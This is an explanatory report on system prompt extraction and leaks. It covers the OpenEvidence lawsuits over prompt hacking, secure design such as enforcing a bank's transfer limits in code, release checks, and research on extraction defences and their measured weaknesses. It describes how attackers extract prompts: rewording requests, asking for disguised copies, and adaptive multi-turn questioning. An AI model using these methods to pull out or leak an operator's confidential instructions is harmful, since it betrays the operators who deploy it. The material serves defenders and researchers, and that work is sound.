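Text obtained by questioning the model may also be a paraphrase. In *Just Ask*, the text extracted from one of Claude Code's subagents had much the same meaning as the original in the client program, but different wording. The exact wording of a rule can matter a great deal. For example, adding "unless the user is a doctor" to "avoid medical advice" changes who can get medical advice.

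Better evidence would be a detail in the leak that nobody could have copied or guessed at the time. If Anthropic later published an oddly worded rule that had already appeared in the leaked text, whoever posted the leak had probably seen a real prompt. An unannounced tool name that later appeared in the product would also help. Such details would support the passages that contain them more than the rest of the document.

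Testing the model's behaviour can provide evidence that a particular leaked rule is genuine, but a rule with no apparent effect may be genuine too. Only the company can confirm a whole prompt, and Anthropic has chosen to publish just one version of each prompt.

### Reasons to keep a prompt private

The easiest argument for publishing system prompts is that keeping them secret doesn't work well. If determined outsiders can get a prompt anyway, hiding it mostly keeps it from ordinary users, who have the most legitimate interest in it.

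This argument is weaker for prompts that are hard to extract, and some companies have good reasons to keep theirs secret. A shop might tell its assistant which details in a refund request suggest fraud, and fraudsters who know the list can leave those details out. However, the shop could publish the assistant's general instructions and put the list in a separate filter on its server, where the model never reads it. The need to hide the list is therefore a reason to keep it out of the prompt, but not much of a reason to hide the prompt itself.

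Related public prompts helped the attacks by Xie and colleagues about as much as the exact text did. If this holds for other products, a company that publishes one version of its prompt may help people attack the versions it withholds. The company would have to weigh that risk against the benefits of publishing to users and researchers, and fix any rule that stops working once people know it.

An AI company shouldn't publish a business customer's instructions without permission, because they belong to the customer. A bank that builds an assistant on the company's model, for example, may describe its internal procedures or an unreleased product in the prompt. The bank's customers may still have an interest in knowing what the assistant is supposed to do, but the bank has to decide how to tell them.

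A company can also show its prompt to a buyer without making it public. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on ideological bias in the language models that US federal agencies buy. The order directs agencies to let vendors show they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documentation, so a vendor may be able to comply without sharing its prompt. The order also tells agencies to avoid requiring model weights where practicable, which suggests that it treats prompts as easier to share than weights.

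The remaining argument is about money. OpenEvidence, whose AI system answers doctors' questions from medical research, says it spent years refining its prompt. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) argues that nobody will invest in such work if competitors can take the result by tricking a chatbot.

Prompt design can take a lot of testing, so this is a fair concern. But OpenEvidence says its product is different because it has access to new medical studies as journals publish them, and the company has content partnerships with publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A competitor with only the prompt would have neither. The prompt may well be valuable, but comparing it to the platform's "brain", as the complaint does, is an exaggeration.

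### Can a system prompt be a trade secret?

US federal law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily learn it by proper means. A competitor breaks the law by acquiring the secret through improper means, or by then using or disclosing it. Misrepresentation counts as improper, but reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it functions) does not.

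This test is hard to apply to system prompts. The owner gives the prompt to a model that answers strangers and may repeat it to them. The law firm Troutman (2025) asks whether information that a model freely provides can still qualify as a trade secret. It is also unclear whether questioning a chatbot is a proper way to obtain its prompt. A competitor who asks under their own name seems to be studying a product, but one who poses as a customer may be misrepresenting themselves.

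OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts on 26 February 2025. It claimed that Mullie had registered with the identification number of a real doctor in Florida and then tried dozens of times to get OpenEvidence's chatbot to reveal its system prompt. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* that this was exactly the kind of case she had expected.

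OpenEvidence said it encrypted its code, trained the model to resist extraction, banned extraction in its terms of use and blocked suspicious accounts. It also said its staff signed confidentiality agreements and only a handful of them could see the prompt. These internal precautions were serious, but the model itself was much more accessible. Any doctor with an identification number could use it without limit, and members of the public could ask a more limited version two questions a week.

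In June 2025, Pathway Medical asked the court to dismiss the case. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot replied, in varying words, that the question was outside its scope. OpenEvidence had included Mullie's questions in its complaint but not the chatbot's answers. It alleged that Pathway had obtained at least part of the prompt, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they can't yet prove.

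The two companies also disagreed about the other claims:

| Claim | OpenEvidence's argument | Pathway's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Pathway used deception to obtain, or try to obtain, the prompt | OpenEvidence never identified the secret, and Pathway obtained nothing |
| Violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking | Pathway got into the system with stolen credentials | The law doesn't cover a website that is open to the public |
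| Breach of contract | The terms of use banned impersonation and attempts to get around protections | The website didn't make users accept the terms, and OpenEvidence suffered no harm |
| Circumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Pathway tried to get past technical protections | Typing questions into a chatbot isn't circumvention, and the attempts failed |

Pathway's best point was that a failed attempt isn't a theft. Its complaint that OpenEvidence hadn't identified the secret was also somewhat persuasive. OpenEvidence called the prompt a "blueprint" and a "crown jewel" but did not show the text to the court, even under seal, which would have kept it from the public. A judge can't easily decide whether a prompt contains anything original without reading it.

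Pathway cited Anthropic's published prompts as evidence that prompts aren't automatically secret. That is true, but the argument is less convincing because one company's decision to publish doesn't show what another company wrote. OpenEvidence's prompt could still qualify as a trade secret if it was original and hidden. Anthropic could hardly claim trade secrecy for the version it published, though it might for the versions it withholds.

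The contract claim avoids most of these difficulties, because a company can ban extraction in its terms whether or not the prompt is secret. Pathway replied that people could use the site without agreeing to anything. That defence is weaker for Mullie than for an anonymous visitor, because he had an account and, according to OpenEvidence, accepted the terms when he registered. OpenEvidence would still have had to show that the questions harmed it.

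The copyright claim could also have affected researchers. Pathway cited a 2024 report in which the US Copyright Office found that the ban on circumvention did not prevent researchers from testing AI systems with adversarial prompts. If a court treated such prompts as circumvention, this research would become legally riskier.

The case also exposed a problem for anyone who sues over prompt extraction. If the model refuses to answer, the owner's precautions look reasonable, but the competitor may not have taken anything. If the model recites the prompt, the owner can prove a loss, but the competitor will say the precautions were too weak. The owner could still win in that situation, because the law requires only reasonable precautions. The owner's chances would probably be better if the competitor had needed a false identity and many attempts than if the model had answered a single question.

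The suit against Pathway raised the main questions but ended without answering them, according to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). In August 2025, Doximity, another medical technology company, announced that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity over similar conduct. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October, keeping its right to sue again, and planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case. At about the same time, it settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

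The Doximity case did not reach a trial either. On 15 October 2026, while the companies were still fighting over what evidence they had to hand over, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the judge that they had agreed to settle in principle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). Five days later, Hughes reported that OpenEvidence and Doximity had settled (2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

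## Defences and what they achieve

A company can try to prevent leaks, or it can build a product that stays safe after one. The second approach is more dependable because the company designs the product on the assumption that outsiders will read every prompt and settings file. Release checks require only that the company knows which files should stay private. Defences against prompt extraction depend on much more, because they must detect an attack or change what the model can repeat.

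### Design for disclosure

OWASP's example of a bank chatbot with a limit of $5,000 a day shows how to build a product that stays safe after a leak. If the payment service carries out any transfer the model requests, a customer who has read the prompt can try to get the model to ignore the limit. The customer can also try to split the money across several chats, since the model may have no record of transfers made in the others.

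The bank can fix this by moving the limit into the payment service. The model still generates the transfer request, but the harness takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the model's output. The service then adds up that customer's transfers for the day. If the customer has already sent $3,200 and tries to send another $2,500, the service rejects the transfer because the $5,700 total would exceed the limit.

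| What happens | Limit only in the prompt | Limit in the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| A customer reads the prompt | They learn the limit and a possible way around it | They learn the limit |
| A customer persuades the model to send $6,000 | The money goes out | The service refuses |
| A customer splits the sum over several chats | The total may pass unnoticed | The service counts every transfer |
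| A planted instruction makes the model pay a stranger | The customer could lose the whole balance | The customer could lose up to $5,000 a day |

The prompt can still mention the limit so that the assistant can explain a refusal. The problem in the last row remains unsolved because the service can't tell whether the customer wanted a payment that is within the limit. The bank could ask the customer to confirm each new recipient outside the chat.

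The assistant's key to the payment service also belongs in the harness, which can attach it after the model has chosen a tool. The key then never enters the context window, so users can't extract it by questioning the model. OWASP also recommends using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, and giving each agent only the privileges it needs. For example, an agent that only answers questions about balances wouldn't have the transfer tool.

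The largest survey of deployed applications, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how much harm this design would prevent. The researchers tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and services from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and judged that 1,064 of the 1,200 (89 percent) leaked their prompts. In some cases the developer confirmed the text. In others, the researchers relied on getting consistent text in at least seven of ten attempts, so some of the leaks they counted could be text that the model reliably invents.

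Secrets such as keys and private service addresses appeared in 1.6 percent of the leaked prompts, or about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained a working key to a map service. Developers could have prevented all these exposures by keeping secrets out of the prompt. But every leaked prompt also revealed how the application worked, and keeping secrets out does not stop a competitor from copying that.

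### Keep private files out of releases

Most of the accidental leaks described earlier had a simple cause, and a simple check could have stopped them.

| Check | Earlier failure it could have stopped | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit list of files to publish | Claude Code's source map, if the list named individual files | A map in a listed folder or inside the program file |
| Inspection of the finished package | Claude Code's source map, whichever step let it in | Anything the inspector doesn't recognize as private |
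| A build that fails if it finds a map or key | Claude Code's source map, and Apple's if the check also covered websites | Prompts that the program needs to run |
| Secret scanning before upload | The xAI employee's key | Unfamiliar types of key, and accounts the company doesn't control |
| Storage that is private by default | Anthropic's draft about Claude Mythos | Files that somebody makes public by mistake |
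| A required login for every database | DeepSeek's exposed logs | Flaws in the software that uses the database |

Inspecting the finished package is more reliable than checking the settings that produce it. The team builds the exact archive it intends to publish, unpacks it and compares the contents with the previous release. A new file of almost 60 MB would be hard to overlook. This works whether the mistake was in the bundler, the exclusion list or a manual step.

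An automatic check of every release should look for separate map files, for the comment that introduces an inline map, and for text that resembles a key. If it finds any of these, it should stop the release rather than only issue a warning, which a busy team can overlook. A team that uses maps for its error reports has to delete them from the release folder before publishing.

Secret scanners search files for known key formats and sometimes for long strings that look random. They are most useful on the programmer's own computer, before the file reaches a public site. After that, a scanner can only alert someone to revoke the key. The alert should go to a team that can revoke the key itself, not only to the employee, as happened in the xAI case. Scanners also need regular updates to recognize newer types of AI-service key.

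Companies need to test their storage settings from outside their own network and without an employee login, because a logged-in employee may not notice that the data is also open to the public. Wiz found DeepSeek's exposed database within minutes, so DeepSeek could presumably have found the exposure with a similar scan.

The evidence for these checks comes from past incidents. It shows that a particular check could have stopped a particular leak, but not how many leaks a company would avoid by adopting all of them.

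### Make extraction harder

A company may still want to hide its prompt from competitors, and the simplest approach is to tell the model to keep it secret. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) found such instructions effective only against attacks the researchers had written by hand. The best instruction in *Just Ask* reduced the similarity of extracted prompts by only 18.4 percent.

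About 52 percent of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues found had a secrecy instruction. This doesn't prove the instructions are useless, because the researchers couldn't read the prompts that didn't leak. If 90 percent of those also had the instruction, 82 percent of applications with it leaked, compared with 97 percent of those without it.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the reason these instructions fail. When a model produces a word, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much the token influences the result. The researchers compared the average attention on the secrecy instruction with the average attention on the attacker's message:

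share for the instruction = instruction ÷ (instruction + attacker's message)

In successful attacks, this share of attention tended to be lower from the first word of the answer. The model turns scores into weights with an exponential function, which enlarges small differences between them. With only two tokens, scores of 1 and 2 would become weights of 27 and 73 percent. The pattern doesn't prove that low attention causes the leak, since a persuasive message could cause both.

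#### Filters on the output

An output filter is ordinary software that checks each answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind blocks any answer that repeats a run of words from the system prompt. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) found this inadequate, because an attacker can ask for the text in an altered form and then restore it.

*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on 264 combinations of 88 prompts and three open models. The filter returned an empty answer if five consecutive tokens matched the prompt. The test used 193 attack queries and counted a leak if the output conveyed the meaning of any sentence in the prompt. The filter protected 42.80 percent of the combinations.

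The defence did worse on larger models, which are better at following an attacker's instructions to disguise the text. Among prompts that assign the model a role, 30 percent leaked from a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 50 percent from one with 8 billion and 95 percent from one with 70 billion.

The filter also blocked legitimate answers. On mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model kept only 5 percent of its original accuracy and the largest model kept 38 percent. The prompts for these problems contained worked examples, and correct solutions probably used many of the same phrases. Requiring a longer match would block fewer good answers but let more of the prompt through.

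*PromptKeeper* detects leaks with a statistical test of how likely the model was to give its answer, instead of matching words. If the test suggests a leak, it generates a new answer with a dummy prompt. Yang and colleagues compared it with six other defences, using 50 real prompts, 200 attack queries for each of three open models, and about 100 ordinary queries for each prompt. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10.

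| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of added wording | 5.25–7.09 | 6.00–7.63 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.53–5.85 | 3.99–5.57 |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 1.12–1.14 | 4.34–5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.08–1.95 | 3.98–4.36 |

The ranges show results across the different models, though Prompt Obfuscation was tested on only two of them. Every defence that clearly reduced leakage also made ordinary answers worse. PromptKeeper relies on answers that don't leak the prompt being about equally likely, but the likelihood of answers to open-ended questions varies a lot, so it misclassifies some of them as leaks.

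#### Prompts that people can't read

Prompt Obfuscation and SysVec replace the prompt's words with numbers that have much the same effect on the model. A model converts every token into a list of numbers before processing it, so a developer can search for other numbers that correspond to no words but produce similar answers. An attacker who gets the model to repeat its instructions then receives something different from the original. In one example from *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024), a query that recovered the entire ordinary prompt produced only a short role-play reply when the prompt was obfuscated.

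ProxyPrompt adds a second goal to the search. It looks for numbers that minimize this total:

difference from the original answers + difference between the extracted text and a decoy

The first part keeps the product useful. In the second part, the developer trains the model to answer requests for its instructions with the decoy "Stop stealing the prompts!" During training, the developer also adds an instruction to disclose the prompt, so the numbers have to produce the decoy despite that instruction.

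ProxyPrompt protected 250 of the 264 combinations, or 94.70 percent. The 14 leaks revealed the general purpose of a classification task but not its detailed instructions. Without the decoy, the method protected 81.06 percent. Ordinary answers kept 93 to 101 percent of their original quality, a much better result than similar methods achieved in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

The tests may explain part of that difference. Four of the five groups of tasks had a correct answer, while Yang and colleagues asked open-ended questions. For the role prompts, Zhuang and colleagues measured quality by the similarity of the answers, which can miss important errors. In their tests, agents that had to plan many steps in a simulated house kept between 78 and 100 percent of their original success after training on 400 examples. With 100 examples, the figure for one task fell to 35 percent.

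ProxyPrompt has had only a small test against an attacker who adapts. GPT-4.1 mini questioned one protected assistant for ten rounds, choosing each question after reading the previous answer, and didn't recover any sentence of the prompt. Another test used three randomly chosen questions in a row, so the attacker wasn't adapting.

The method also can't stop outsiders from inferring rules from ordinary answers, because it has to preserve those answers. It therefore protects wording and detailed examples better than it protects rules that affect every answer.

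Most developers who use commercial models can't apply this defence, because it requires access to the weights and a way to give the model numbers instead of text. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that model providers could offer it as a service. Each prompt took between 5 and 67 minutes to convert on a high-end processor in the recommended setting, and the developer has to repeat the conversion after changing the protected text.

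Yang and colleagues' defence, AREA, makes a smaller change. It keeps the readable prompt and secrecy instruction, and adds trained numbers that draw the model's attention back to the instruction. They report that it protects the prompt about as well as Prompt Obfuscation and SysVec, with answers that scored over 33 percent better on average. AREA needs access to the weights too. For developers without that access, *PSM* (2025) proposes an automated search for better protective wording that keeps the assistant useful.

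#### Detection before the model answers

Another option is to block suspicious messages. *Proxy Barrier* sends each message to a second model whose only task is to repeat it. If the second model does something else, the message probably contains an instruction that overrode its task, and the system blocks it. The best result reported in the paper is 98.8 percent effectiveness.

Conventional detectors examine each message separately and can miss a large share of attacks. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Meta's PromptGuard caught only about 35 percent of the queries from an automated attack called LeakAgent. Zhuang and colleagues tried the attack queries that a version of the same detector had missed on the two larger models and recovered nearly every prompt. Catching many attacks is therefore little help if the remaining ones work.

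*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* proposes AdvGuard, a detector that also looks for connections between messages. It links each new message to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rewording the same request creates a growing group of linked messages. Once a group reaches 30 messages, AdvGuard tests whether it is unusually large and closely linked. An honest user revising an essay can also create a large group, so a small neural network then examines the pattern of links.

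In tests on mixed traffic where one query in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught 91 to 100 percent of attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of legitimate ones. Most services probably receive a far smaller share of attacks. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, a 3.4 percent false alarm rate would produce about 3,400 false alarms per 100,000 queries, and at most 100 correct ones. AdvGuard can block the rest of a user's session after flagging a group of queries, so a false alarm may block more than one legitimate query. It raised no false alarms on some of the test data, so an operator would have to measure the rate on its own traffic.

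An attacker who needs fewer than 30 related messages faces only AdvGuard's first stage, which examines each message alone. That stage caught at least 95 percent of attacks in one test but only 69 percent in another. At the lower rate, an attacker who sent three independent messages would have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one past it. That message would still have to work on the model, but *Just Ask* often needed only a few turns.

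The researchers also tested AdvGuard against two automated attacks that adapt to the model's answers and refusals. Without a defence, the attacks recovered the exact prompt in 73 to 95 percent of cases. AdvGuard reduced this to at most 1 percent, and PromptKeeper and Prompt Obfuscation did about as well in most cases. These results are encouraging, but neither attack was designed to defeat AdvGuard. The test also excluded attackers who divide their questions among several accounts or put them on a web page for an agent to read, as Li and colleagues did.

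Research on prompt injection shows that knowing the defence can help an attacker a great deal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences, one that marks the trusted text and one that repeats the user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Prompt extraction is a different task, so these rates don't apply to it. Still, a low leak rate against a fixed list of questions is weak evidence that a determined attacker will fail.

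### Protect prompts and settings from changes

A company that accepts that people will read its prompts still has to stop them from changing those prompts. It can keep each prompt in version control, which records every change, who made it and when. A second employee should approve each change before it reaches customers. These steps catch mistakes, but they don't stop an intruder who edits the live database directly.

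The server itself needs to check that each prompt is the one staff approved. When staff approve a prompt, the company can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. Before using a prompt, the server computes the hash again and compares it with the approved one. If they differ, it uses the last approved version and alerts somebody. The company has to store the approved hashes and prompts somewhere the database's users can't change them, or an intruder could replace both.

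This could have exposed the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt when it took effect, as long as the person who made the change couldn't also approve it. For a platform such as Lilli, the company could also let the application read prompts but not change them. A command that an outsider inserts through an SQL injection flaw normally runs with the application's permissions, so it couldn't change the prompts either.

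These controls slow changes down, since staff can no longer reword an instruction and have it take effect immediately. They also work less well with prompts such as ProxyPrompt's, because a reviewer can't tell what a list of numbers instructs the model to do. The reviewer would have to approve the original text and check that the numbers came from it.

The flaws that Check Point found in Claude Code showed that agent settings need the same care as code. A team should review every new hook, tool server or service address before anybody uses the project. Developers can open unfamiliar projects in a sandbox that contains no valuable credentials.

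### After a leak

A company that has exposed keys should revoke them before removing the files that contain them, because deleting a file doesn't disable a key that somebody has already copied. The company should then check how each key was used from the time it became public, which may be weeks before anyone noticed the leak.

The next step is to list the rules in the leaked material and find out what enforces each one. If the payment service enforces the bank's transfer limit, nothing has to change. If only the model enforces it, the bank should turn off transfers until it has moved the limit into code. Rewording the prompt would achieve little, since an old copy can still help an attacker. Leaked permission checks also need new tests, because outsiders can now look for mistakes in them.

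Malware posing as the leaked Claude Code source appeared on the first day, so users need a warning that same day. It should tell them where to get the genuine program and that unofficial copies may be malicious.

A takedown can make copies harder to find and discourage companies from using them openly. It can't restore secrecy, because it doesn't reach privately saved copies, and even a small share of these is enough to keep the material available. If 1,000 people downloaded a file and each had an independent 1 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that no copy survived would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent.
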